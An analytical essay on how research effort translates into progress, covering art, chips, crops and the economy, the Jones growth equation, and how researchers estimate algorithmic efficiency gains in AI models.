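
In live performance, returns are linear, because twice as many hours of playing give audiences twice as many concerts. In *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966), William Baumol and William Bowen observed that playing a string quartet takes as many people and as much time as it did when the composer wrote it. One evening's concert doesn't make the next one any quicker to perform, so a constant staff produces a constant number of concerts a year. Research differs in that even a constant staff adds to a stock of methods.

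### Does art behave like mining?

The writer Holden Karnofsky argues in *Where's Today's Beethoven?* that ideas get harder to find in art as well as in science. He counted critically acclaimed artists, writers and musicians between 1400 and 1950 and found that their number rose but stayed roughly level per person. The per-person figure fell only when he adjusted for the growing share of people with enough education and health to have a realistic chance of producing great work. Acclaimed books since 1400 show a similar decline after this adjustment.

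For recent decades, Karnofsky used critics' lists of the top 1,000 films and albums and the top 100 television series and video games. The number of listed albums fell after about 1980 even without adjusting for population, and the number of listed films had begun to fall before 1970. If the equal-odds rule holds and critics are fair, a year with twice as many albums should have twice as many on the list. But Karnofsky puts little trust in the population adjustment for these newer art forms.

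Karnofsky compares three explanations:

- Innovation as mining: early artists took the easiest good ideas, so later ones need more effort to match them.
- A golden age: some earlier culture was better at supporting great work.
- Bad taste: critics overrate old work, so the decline is partly or wholly an illusion.

Karnofsky doubts the golden age explanation, that past culture was better at producing great work, because output per potential artist usually peaks when an art form first becomes popular and then declines steadily. If culture were the main cause, later peaks should be more common. Evidence from technology also supports the mining explanation, that ideas get harder to find as the easier ones are used up. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort in technology has risen without faster progress.

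Good melodies don't get used up like oil, but new ones can still become harder to find. Karnofsky's explanation, in *How artistic ideas could get harder to find*, is that audiences enjoy a work less if it resembles something they already know, so every great work rules out others. But earlier works also provide material, as *Romeo and Juliet* did for *West Side Story*. Karnofsky thinks ideas might not get harder to find for artists who want only to please devoted fans of innovation, or only to sell widely. The difficulty is greatest for those who want to be both original and accessible.

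This mechanism shouldn't apply to algorithms. Karnofsky notes that film sequels are usually worse than the originals, but new versions of software are almost always better, because users want software to be useful and don't mind if it repeats what worked before.

Many readers blamed the critics. One pointed out that Rolling Stone's 2004 and 2021 lists of the best songs both put the peak of music decades in the past, but the peak was about seven years later in the 2021 list. That looks like a shift in what the voters were nostalgic for. Others suggested that Beethoven set the standard by which people judge classical music, or that recognising a genius takes centuries.

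Another objection was that critics can't keep up. If 10,000 serious books appear each year instead of 100, reviewers still have time to discuss only a few. Karnofsky accepts this as part of the answer in *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven"*. But he replies that the very best works now come from a much larger pool, so they should still win more acclaim than before, and they don't seem to.

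The best-of-n results weaken that reply. With an exponential tail, going from 1,000 musicians to 100,000 raises the expected best by only about 60%. The average gap between the best and second-best musicians stays the same in absolute terms, but falls from 13% of the best musician's level to 8%. One reader had suggested that today's Beethovens go unnoticed because they no longer stand as far above their peers, and a thin tail does imply a smaller proportional lead. With a Pareto tail, that lead wouldn't shrink.

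Karnofsky later gave more weight to bad taste as an explanation for apparent stagnation in art, and allowed that people might find no stagnation if reputation didn't influence them. His argument about science and technology stayed the same. *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"* predicts that progress will slow by default unless the number of innovators keeps growing, possibly with the help of AI. I think he was right to revise his view of art, because acclaim depends too much on the people giving it to show how quality responds to effort. The lists are therefore poor evidence that innovation in art works like mining.

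### AI research as creative work

If AI research worked like creative work, most ideas would fail and a few would account for much of the progress. New records would become rarer, but efficiency would not necessarily approach a ceiling.

The returns would depend largely on whether successful ideas can be combined. A developer can combine a better way of filtering training data with a better optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model during training, but usually has to choose between two optimisers for the same part of the model. If attempts succeed at a steady rate and their gains multiply, efficiency grows exponentially with effort, as in field Q. If each success replaces the last, only the best one counts, and the returns depend on the tail of the distribution.

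The unit matters here too. If the number of times an idea doubles efficiency has a thin exponential tail, efficiency itself has a thicker Pareto tail. If ideas average one doubling each, doubling the number of attempts adds 0.69 doublings to the best idea, so r is 0.69. For r to be above one, ideas would have to average more than about 1.4 doublings.

Independent attempts can all happen at once, so a large workforce would waste little effort on duplication if its members tried different things. Copies of one AI model, however, might try similar things. Combining earlier successes also takes time, because those successes have to come first.

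More capable researchers might help by choosing better ideas, but only if results follow some pattern. Cunningham distinguishes random landscapes from regular ones, where known results help predict new ones. In a random landscape, intelligence helps little, and progress depends on how many ideas people can test. Doubling the number of AI researchers without more experiment compute would then mostly add untested ideas.

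Cunningham classes algorithm optimisation as a regular landscape, where better predictions could prevent many failed experiments. By contrast, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents a model in which firms that fully automate their research stop combining distant ideas. But this result follows largely from the model's assumption that AI cannot help with such combinations when humans have no part in the work. If AI systems learn to predict which experiments will succeed, past returns to hiring more researchers may understate the returns to making researchers more capable.

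## One growth equation for both cases, and what it shows in other technologies

Economists can describe both kinds of work with a single equation. Charles Jones, who later built the recipe model, proposed it in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). For AI research it reads:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

- dA/dt is the pace of progress, or how fast efficiency is rising at a given moment.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. It also absorbs the choice of units, such as whether effort counts researchers or dollars.
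- R^λ is the contribution of current research effort, R. The duplication exponent, λ, is one if twice the effort doubles the pace. If λ is one half, twice the effort raises the pace by only 41%, because parallel workers partly repeat each other.
- A^(1−β) is the effect of past progress on present progress. The difficulty exponent, β, is zero if each researcher keeps adding the same percentage to efficiency, as in field Q. It is one if each researcher keeps adding the same absolute amount, as in field P.

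Dividing both sides by A makes β easier to interpret:

percentage growth in A = δ × R^λ / A^β

If β is one, doubling efficiency halves the percentage growth that a given research staff can achieve. If β is two, it cuts that growth to a quarter. If β is negative, growth speeds up even with a fixed staff.

Jones was modifying a 1990 model by the economist Paul Romer, in which λ is one and β is zero. In Romer's model, permanently doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. But the number of researchers in the United States had risen enormously while economic growth stayed roughly constant. If β is above zero, the growth rate falls over time when the number of researchers is fixed, so steady growth requires ever more researchers. Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on things like population growth.

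The equation also separates the three meanings of "doubling effort doubles progress". The pace claim is true if λ is one, the constant-growth claim is true if β is zero, and the cumulative claim depends on both exponents.

### From the equation to the returns

To find out what cumulative effort achieves, we move every A to the left side and integrate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the result for AI research:

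A^β = A₀^β + β × δ × ∫R^λ dt

A₀ is efficiency at the start, and the integral adds up all later effort after a deduction for duplication. If λ is one, there is no deduction and the integral equals cumulative effort, E. Once E is large enough that A₀ no longer matters, A grows in proportion to E^(1/β), which is the power law from the list of candidate curves, with r = 1/β.

If λ is below one, the efficiency gain from doubling cumulative effort depends on how the effort doubles. Employing twice as many people in every year multiplies the integral by 2^λ and therefore efficiency by 2^(λ/β). Employing the same people for twice as long multiplies the integral by two and efficiency by 2^(1/β). With λ at one half and β at one, the larger staff raises efficiency by 41%, while the longer project doubles it.

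In most fields that economists study, effort has grown roughly exponentially. Cumulative effort then grows at the same rate as yearly effort, and the integral grows λ times as fast. The return to research is therefore:

r = λ/β

There is a shortcut for fields where growth is steady. Percentage growth in A can stay constant only if R^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, so λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives:

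r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of effort

If effort doubles every year and efficiency doubles every two years, r is one half. We can calculate this without knowing λ or β separately, which helps because their effects are hard to distinguish.

The table shows how efficiency changes with cumulative effort for three values of r, with initial efficiency and λ both set to one.

| r | β | A after one doubling of E | After two | After three | Work for each doubling of A, compared with the previous one |
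|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 4 times |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1.41 times |

After three doublings, efficiency is over twenty times as high with the highest return as with the lowest. Yet β is positive in all three cases, so ideas are still getting harder to find.

### Where the two comparisons fit

Depletion, recombination and duplication each push one of the exponents in a particular direction.

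| What happens | In extraction or creative work | In AI research | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use up the easy ideas | Drillers find the giant oil fields early | Developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once | Raises β |
| Some finds make others possible | A new ingredient allows many new recipes | A new model design gives researchers new parts to improve | Lowers β |
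| New attempts have a higher record to beat | A new sorting method must be faster than every existing one | A new optimiser must beat the best existing one | Raises β |
| People make the same attempt at the same time | Two wells test the same ground | Two teams test the same idea | Lowers λ |

Removing the duplicated text is Tadepalli's example of an easy gain that AI research has already used up. Another is correcting the balance between model size and training data.

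A positive β doesn't show that a field is running out of ideas. In Kortum's model, where the supply of techniques never shrinks, β equals the tail exponent α if draws are proportional to effort. If α is 2, r is 1/2. A field that is depleting its supply of techniques could have the same β, because β measures only the net effect of everything that makes progress easier or harder as efficiency rises.

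### What a constant β leaves out

The equation treats β as a fixed number, but a ceiling makes it rise. How early it rises depends on what researchers are using up. Suppose there is no duplication and each unit of effort finds a constant share of the remaining stock, as in the basic depletion law. That stock could be units of efficiency, which add up like barrels of oil, or it could be doublings of efficiency. It could also be wasted computing power, the difference between what current algorithms need for a task and what the best possible algorithm would need.

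| Share of the highest possible efficiency reached | β if the stock is units of efficiency | β if the stock is doublings | β if the stock is wasted compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 9.5 | 9 |

All three columns follow the same depletion law, so people who agree that AI research is like mining could still expect quite different returns, at least until the field nears its limit.

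Wasted compute is the most misleading case, because early progress gives no sign that anything is running out. Suppose a task takes 1,000 units of compute, the best possible algorithm would need one unit, and each unit of research effort removes 10% of the remaining waste. The first unit of effort cuts the requirement to about 900 and the second to about 810. Each of these steps raises efficiency by 11%, so the record looks like field Q, with β at zero. After 40 units of effort, the task needs 15.8 units of compute, and the next unit of effort still raises efficiency by 10%. That gain falls to 7% after 60 units of effort and 2% after 80, because almost no waste remains.

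Constant percentage gains can therefore continue for a long time even as a fixed stock is used up. To predict when they will end, a forecaster would need an independent estimate of the floor.

New approaches can also reset β. The blog post *Breakthroughs rare and decreasing* describes smooth progress in chips and AI as the sum of hundreds of S-curves. Engineers scale up one idea until it reaches its physical limits, then move on to another. If that is right, β rises within each curve and falls when people move to the next one. A β estimated from decades of data would then be an average over many curves, and it would predict the future well only if new curves kept arriving at the same rate.

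### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the best-known application of the equation, tests whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant percentage growth. For each field, the team divided yearly growth by the number of researchers and called the result research productivity. Where they had only spending data, they estimated how many researchers the money could pay for by dividing spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. If β were zero, research productivity would stay constant.

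Research productivity fell almost everywhere. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Growth in effort accounts for most of that fall, and slower economic growth accounts for less than a factor of two. At this rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same speed.

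An earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), gives values of β with λ set to one. The last column below shows these values converted to returns. Each crop has two values because the team measured research productivity in two ways.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
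| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 | 0.14 or 0.22 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 6.3 or 3.8 | 0.16 or 0.26 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 6.8 or 3.7 | 0.15 or 0.27 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 | 0.40 or undefined |
| Sales of listed companies | Three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.91 |

Chips have by far the highest return in the table, even though their research productivity fell faster than the whole economy's. The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold over 43 years, which is just over four doublings. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times in the same period, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of output. In Bloom and colleagues' framework, ideas for better chips were unusually easy to find. They explain that research productivity in chips fell quickly because effort rose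 so quickly, perhaps because computing is useful in so many industries.

These returns hardly depend on the assumption about duplication. If λ were one half instead of one, every β in the table would halve, but r would stay about the same because it is the ratio of two growth rates.

The values of r depend on the unit of output. Suppose we count how many transistors fit along one edge of a chip instead of on its surface. That number grows half as fast, so r falls from 5 to 2.5 without any change in the chips or the research. Comparing r across fields therefore makes sense only if the units are comparable in some way, and a doubling of transistors is probably worth less than a doubling of corn yields. For AI, the unit that bears directly on automated research is the number of AI researchers a given stock of chips can run.

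The study gives no β for medicine because the output it measures there is not a growth rate. Bloom and colleagues divided years of life saved per 100,000 people by the number of publications about the disease. Between 1985 and 2006, the gain per published clinical trial on cancer fell from more than eight years to just over one. It had risen substantially in the decade before that, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some areas get easier to find before they get harder. A constant β cannot produce this rise and fall. The size of the decline also depends heavily on how one counts effort. Between 1975 and 2006, research productivity for cancer fell 4.8-fold per clinical trial but only 1.2-fold per publication of any kind.

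Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year across the whole economy, much the same as in the case studies of products such as corn and chips. They used economy-wide figures, which include new kinds of product, to test whether inventing new product lines offsets the declines within old ones. If it did, research productivity would have held steady for the economy even as it fell in every industry.

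The company data help test whether each firm's research is as productive as ever and there are simply more firms. Among 469 listed companies followed for three decades, research effort grew 3.8-fold on average and research productivity fell 9.2-fold. Productivity was roughly constant at fewer than 5% of the companies and rose at about 12%. The sample includes only companies whose sales grew in each decade, but dropping that requirement changed the results little.

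### Is constant percentage growth the right yardstick?

Some economists object to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as at the start. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* finds it unsurprising that going from 32 million to 64 million takes many more researchers than going from one to two did. On this view, exponential models should not be the default just because they are easy to write down.

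Bloom and colleagues largely accept this objection. They define an idea as something that raises output by a constant percentage, and they write that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The objection changes how the result should be described, but not the measured relationship between effort and output, which matters more for forecasting AI progress.

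A more serious criticism is that calculating β from the data doesn't test the equation. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, point out that a researcher can always match the record perfectly by choosing a different β for each industry and period. Anything that slows growth, such as regulation or weaker competition, then affects the calculated β as well. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) adds that poor data, a wrong model, and inputs and outputs that move together can make estimates of the equation unreliable.

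These problems are worst for the whole economy, where many things besides research affect growth. They matter less for chips and crops, because a count of transistors doesn't depend on market structure the way sales do. Those cases are also closer to algorithmic efficiency, which measures performance on a fixed technical task.

### More patents per dollar

Fort and colleagues divide the path from research to growth into two steps, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. They measure ideas by patents, which they match to nearly all private American employers between 1977 and 2021. They reason that if ideas were getting harder to find, the same amount of research should have produced fewer patents over time.

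They find that patents per dollar of research spending, after inflation, fell among listed companies but rose among firms as a whole. Listed companies account for a shrinking share of patents, so studies that look only at them miss a growing part of American invention. Citations and "breakthrough" patents per dollar also rose. Firms' patenting became more responsive to their own research spending. In the late 1970s, doubling a firm's spending went with about 20% more patents, and by the 2010s it went with about 39% more.

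The second step also held up. Sales per worker grew faster at firms whose patent stock grew faster, and this link did not weaken. But the growth that firms would have had without any new patents declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be benefiting less from each other's ideas.

Whether this contradicts Bloom and colleagues depends largely on what a patent represents. If every patent adds the same amount to the stock of ideas, A, then patents per researcher are proportional to A^(1−β), which rises as the stock grows if β is below one. With β at one half, a fourfold increase in the stock doubles patents per researcher and halves percentage growth per researcher. Both teams would then be right, and percentage growth would still slow for a fixed research staff.

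If every patent instead raises productivity by a fixed percentage, as Kortum assumed, the two results conflict. Something other than a shortage of ideas must then explain why so much more research has not brought faster growth. We can't tell from the patent data which reading is correct. The count would also rise if the patent office had become more lenient, though the citation and breakthrough figures make it less likely that leniency explains the whole increase.

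Patents have become more responsive to spending, but this response measures what happens when one firm does more research at a given time. It therefore resembles λ for a single firm, and it could rise without any change in β.

Klüppel and Knott, in *Are ideas being fished out?*, tested β more directly. They found that American firms produce more new knowledge when the existing stock of knowledge is larger. This is good evidence against the strong version of the mining comparison, in which each discovery makes the next one harder. But the finding only implies that β is below one. A fixed staff would produce constant percentage growth only if new knowledge rose in full proportion to the stock.

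Others think the slowdown comes from what happens after an idea is found. Karthik Tadepalli's Asterisk essay, *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, argues that ideas may have become harder to sell. *Breakthroughs rare and decreasing* replies that lower growth for a given number of patents is what one would expect if each new idea is worth less than the last. Fort and colleagues find that a firm's own patents predict its growth as well as they ever did, which fits this reply poorly. Tadepalli's 2026 model of AI research, however, assumes that ideas get harder to find.

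Another explanation is that people differ in how well they suit research. According to Ekerdt and Wu (2024), whom Fort and colleagues cite, this makes average research productivity fall for a time when more people move from production into research. If so, the headcount overstates the growth in real effort, and r is higher than it appears.

### Rising returns for each company

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) compares companies' research spending with their productivity, without using patents. It uses Census records for American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, with over 670,000 yearly observations of individual plants. Up to 1991, doubling a company's research spending was associated with about 0.7% higher productivity the following year. Between 2008 and 2018, it was associated with about 1.3% higher productivity. Companies might spend more when they expect to do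 well, so the paper also uses changes in tax credits to predict spending, and the results are nearly the same.

The financial return on an additional dollar rose even more, from 8.8% to 23.5%, assuming research loses 15% of its value each year. Other assumptions about this loss change the level of the return, but it at least doubled in every case.

Ando and colleagues also argue that if research really became 8–10% less productive every year, as the company figures in Bloom and colleagues imply, firms should have cut their research spending, but they increased it. However, spending more can make sense even when research becomes less productive. A 1% improvement in a chip is worth far more in a large market than in a small one, so a company can sensibly pay many more researchers to achieve it.

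Their own explanation for the high returns is that companies' inventions now become obsolete faster, so research has to earn more per year because it earns money for fewer years. Interest rates and research costs both fell, so they rule out increases in either as the cause and conclude that rivals must be replacing each other's products more quickly. Nokia, for example, gave up developing cheap smartphones when Apple and Google produced better ones.

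This means every company can earn more from research while the economy grows no faster, because part of one company's gain is another's loss. The comparison is also between companies in the same year, so it leaves out anything that makes research harder for all of them at once. Rising private returns are therefore weak evidence about β, though they do count against the idea that research has stopped working. They also suggest that growth in one AI company's revenue or market share is not a reliable measure of progress in the field.

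### Growth by constant additions

In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon gives another reason to question exponential growth as the benchmark. He finds that productivity grows by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. Percentage growth therefore slows without any special cause, as in field P. Over short periods the two patterns are nearly identical. If productivity starts at 100, adding two points a year gives 120 after ten years, while constant 2% growth gives 122. After fifty years, the figures are 200 and 269.

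With a fixed research staff, constant additions to productivity would mean that β is one. But American research effort has grown by about 4.3% a year since the 1930s, doubling every 16 years. If productivity rose by the same number of points in each 16-year period, every doubling of effort added the same amount, which gives the logarithmic curve, on which β keeps rising. Combined with the growth in research, Philippon's finding therefore implies worse long-run returns than the 0.29 in the table. Fort and colleagues regard their rising patent figures as indirect evidence against such linear growth in ideas.

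Individual technologies don't all improve by constant additions. If chips had kept adding as many transistors every two years as they did in the first two, they would have improved about 22-fold between 1971 and 2014 instead of about three-million-fold. Similarly, if the efficiency of algorithms for matching GPT-2 had doubled in the first nine months and then grown by the same amount every nine months, it would have risen about tenfold in seven years instead of 700-fold. We can't infer r from the 700-fold gain alone, however, because research effort also grew over those years.

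## Measuring progress in AI algorithms

To calculate the return to AI research, forecasters divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Growth in efficiency is hard to measure because nobody can observe it directly. At best, researchers can infer it from how much computing power a developer used to train a model and how well the model performs.

### Subtracting the effect of compute

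Researchers usually fit a curve to show how performance rises with training compute when the methods stay the same. They use the curve to estimate how much compute the old methods would need to match a newer model, a quantity known as effective compute. Then they divide effective compute by the compute the newer model actually used and credit the ratio to better algorithms. Economists measure technical progress in much the same way, as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain.

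Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a model's benchmark score. An older model used one unit of compute and scores 50. A newer model, released two years later, used four units and scores 66. With the old methods, scoring 66 would have taken 10^1.6, or about 40, units. The newer model used about a tenth of that, so algorithmic efficiency rose about tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

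The estimate depends heavily on the fitted curve. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points instead of 10, the old methods would have needed only 6.3 units of compute to score 66. In that case, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.6 in two years, or 26% a year.

Anson Ho gives a real example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b in 2025 with about the same amount of compute, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Based on a curve fitted to other GPT models, the difference amounts to a gain of two to five times a year, or 32-fold to about 3,000-fold over five years.

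Researchers who want a trend across the whole field need many models. Some pick a level of performance and track how the least compute needed to reach it changes over time. Few models are available for any one level, so this can produce absurd results, such as one estimate of 30,000-fold progress a year. Others fit a single statistical model to the compute, performance and release dates of many models at once. Ho did this in 2024, and he now points out that he assumed every lab had equally good software at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

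### Five measures of progress

Ho and colleagues based the 2024 estimate on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They studied progress in pretraining, the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Tadepalli, they found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, so efficiency rose about 2.7-fold a year. People often round this to three. The figure is now mostly of historical interest because the data stop in 2023 and exclude post-training, in which developers train the model further to follow instructions, reason and carry out tasks.

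Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that algorithmic progress across all training was about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold. This is a judgement rather than a fitted result because developers publish too little about how much compute they spend on post-training.

Forecasters of automated research care more about inference compute, the computing power needed to run a trained model, because it determines how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can support. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using models that anyone can download. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, it found that efficiency rose by 1.17 log points a year, which is a factor of e^1.17, or about 3.2.

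Prices before any such deduction have fallen much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the benchmark and the score. Part of the fall comes from developers spending more on training to make models cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that spending 10 to 100 times as much on training lets them cut inference compute by a factor of ten.

The last two measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, track what the best models can do, so researchers have to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more compute. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon doubled every 196 days (about 6.4 months) between 2019 and 2025, and METR reported in November 2026 that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

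Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much of this growth comes from algorithms. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used nearly the same methods for every size. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute, with a similar slope in both families. From this slope, they estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about 3.5-fold a year, or 1.27 log points. Training compute was growing 4.5-fold a year, or 1.50 log points, so algorithms account for 1.27 / (1.27 + 1.50), or 46%, of the growth in the horizon.

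| Measure | Progress from algorithms | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute for a fixed level of text prediction | 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3) | Model designs, optimisers, pretraining data | Post-training, the cost of running models, anything after 2023 |
| Compute for the whole of training | About tenfold a year (2 to 50) | Pretraining and post-training, including better data | The cost of running models |
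| Inference compute for a fixed GPQA Diamond score | 3.2-fold a year (1.5 to 6.8) | Anything that lets a cheaper model reach the score | Models that developers don't release, extra compute spent on training |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 52% of the index's growth | Results on many benchmarks | Abilities that no benchmark tests |
| METR's time horizon | 46% of its growth, which implies 3.5-fold a year (2 to 37) | Ability to finish long tasks, mostly in software | Work with unclear goals or no automatic scoring |

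The ranges show the uncertainty in each estimate. They are not strictly comparable, because the second is an 80% range, the third is a 90% range, and the other two are 95% ranges.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that put algorithmic progress at roughly three- to fourfold a year, including a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because there is no reason to expect the three estimates to match. One is about predicting text, another is about the price of answering science questions, and Amodei's is an insider's impression.

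Other choices give very different results. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach each level of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks. The compute needed halves every two months, averaged across levels with weights the author chose by judgement. The pretraining estimates Ho collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error bars.

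The faster rates are hard to reconcile with how models have changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If algorithms had become ten times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Ho thinks better data explains part of this discrepancy, and that some algorithms bring much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones.

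### Retraining models with old parts

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the measured progress. They ran an ablation experiment on a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), replacing one component at a time with an older version and retraining the model. For each version, they recorded how much compute it needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

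Most of the newer components helped only a little. A better way of encoding each word's position in the text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the simple formula that each artificial neuron applies, reduced it by a factor of 1.17. The choice of schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, made a difference of less than 5%. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling the numbers inside the model before each layer instead of after it.

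The gains also overlapped. When the team put back four old components at once, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, although testing each one separately had implied a factor of 3.55. Parts of a modern model are designed to work together, so an old part may do worse in a new model than it did among other old parts. This weakens the idea that algorithmic improvements multiply. If they overlap this much, a long list of published improvements is a poor guide to total progress.

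Together, the tested changes made the modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017. Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain, even with generous allowances for changes they couldn't test, such as better data. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

The team therefore trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. Some loss always remains because no model can predict text perfectly, and the team put this floor at 1.9. The loss above the floor fell in proportion to compute^(−0.067) for LSTMs and compute^(−0.093) for Transformers. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in a Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The measured advantage rose from 7.9-fold at the higher of two loss levels to 29-fold at the lower one, which takes more compute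 to reach.

Improvements like this produce scale-dependent progress, meaning they help big training runs more than small ones. The changes to Transformers since 2017 showed almost no such effect. A Transformer with the old components improved with compute at nearly the same rate as a modern one.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent change. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with more compute mostly build bigger models and increase the training data more slowly. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. The older recipe wastes more and more compute as training runs grow, so the gain from switching to the newer one also grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed each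 recipe.

| Change | Gain at the compute levels of 2023 | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total efficiency gain for the largest training runs corresponds to about 2.1-fold a year. For runs of 10^16 arithmetic operations, roughly a millionth of the size, efficiency rose only about 20-fold in the same period, or 1.3-fold a year, which is slower than hardware improved. Cunningham and colleagues cite higher rates from the same study, 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

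The frontier figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations and the table applies to 1.3 × 10^22. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The LSTM might also have scaled better with more careful tuning, since researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time learning to scale LSTMs. The conclusion that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is more certain than the total, because it held in every variation the team tried.

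The gains look more like those in songwriting than in routine engineering, since most changes achieved little and one accounted for nearly three-quarters of the doublings. But unlike a hit song, which succeeds when it comes out, the Transformer gained a larger advantage as developers bought more chips. Researchers without enough compute might discard a similar invention today because it might look unimpressive in a small experiment.

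### When compute growth looks like research

If progress depends on scale, the standard method can report discoveries that nobody made. The method assumes that capability depends on efficiency multiplied by training compute:

C = A × T

Here C is capability, on a scale that rises in proportion to compute when the algorithms stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case of scale dependence:

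C = min(A, T) × T

In this version, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Once A exceeds T, capability equals T², so further discoveries add nothing until developers train larger models.

Suppose researchers already know an algorithm with an A of 1,000. For two years, developers quadruple their compute each year and change nothing else. Then compute stops growing, and researchers improve the algorithm tenfold a year.

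| Year | Compute (T) | True quality of the best algorithm (A) | Capability (C) | Efficiency by the standard method (C/T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,000 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 1,000 | 256 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 10,000 | 256 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 100,000 | 256 | 16 |

The standard method shows efficiency rising fourfold a year while nobody discovers anything. It also fails to register a hundredfold improvement that researchers make. An estimate of returns to research based on the first three years would attribute gains to researchers that came from buying chips. A forecaster who used that estimate to predict what automated researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips would greatly overestimate their progress.

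Real progress lies somewhere between these two formulas. Many of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested help small and large models equally, as the first formula assumes. But together those changes improved efficiency only 2.6-fold over eleven years, or about 9% a year. Tadepalli treats this figure as one of four estimates of efficiency progress, alongside others of around threefold a year.

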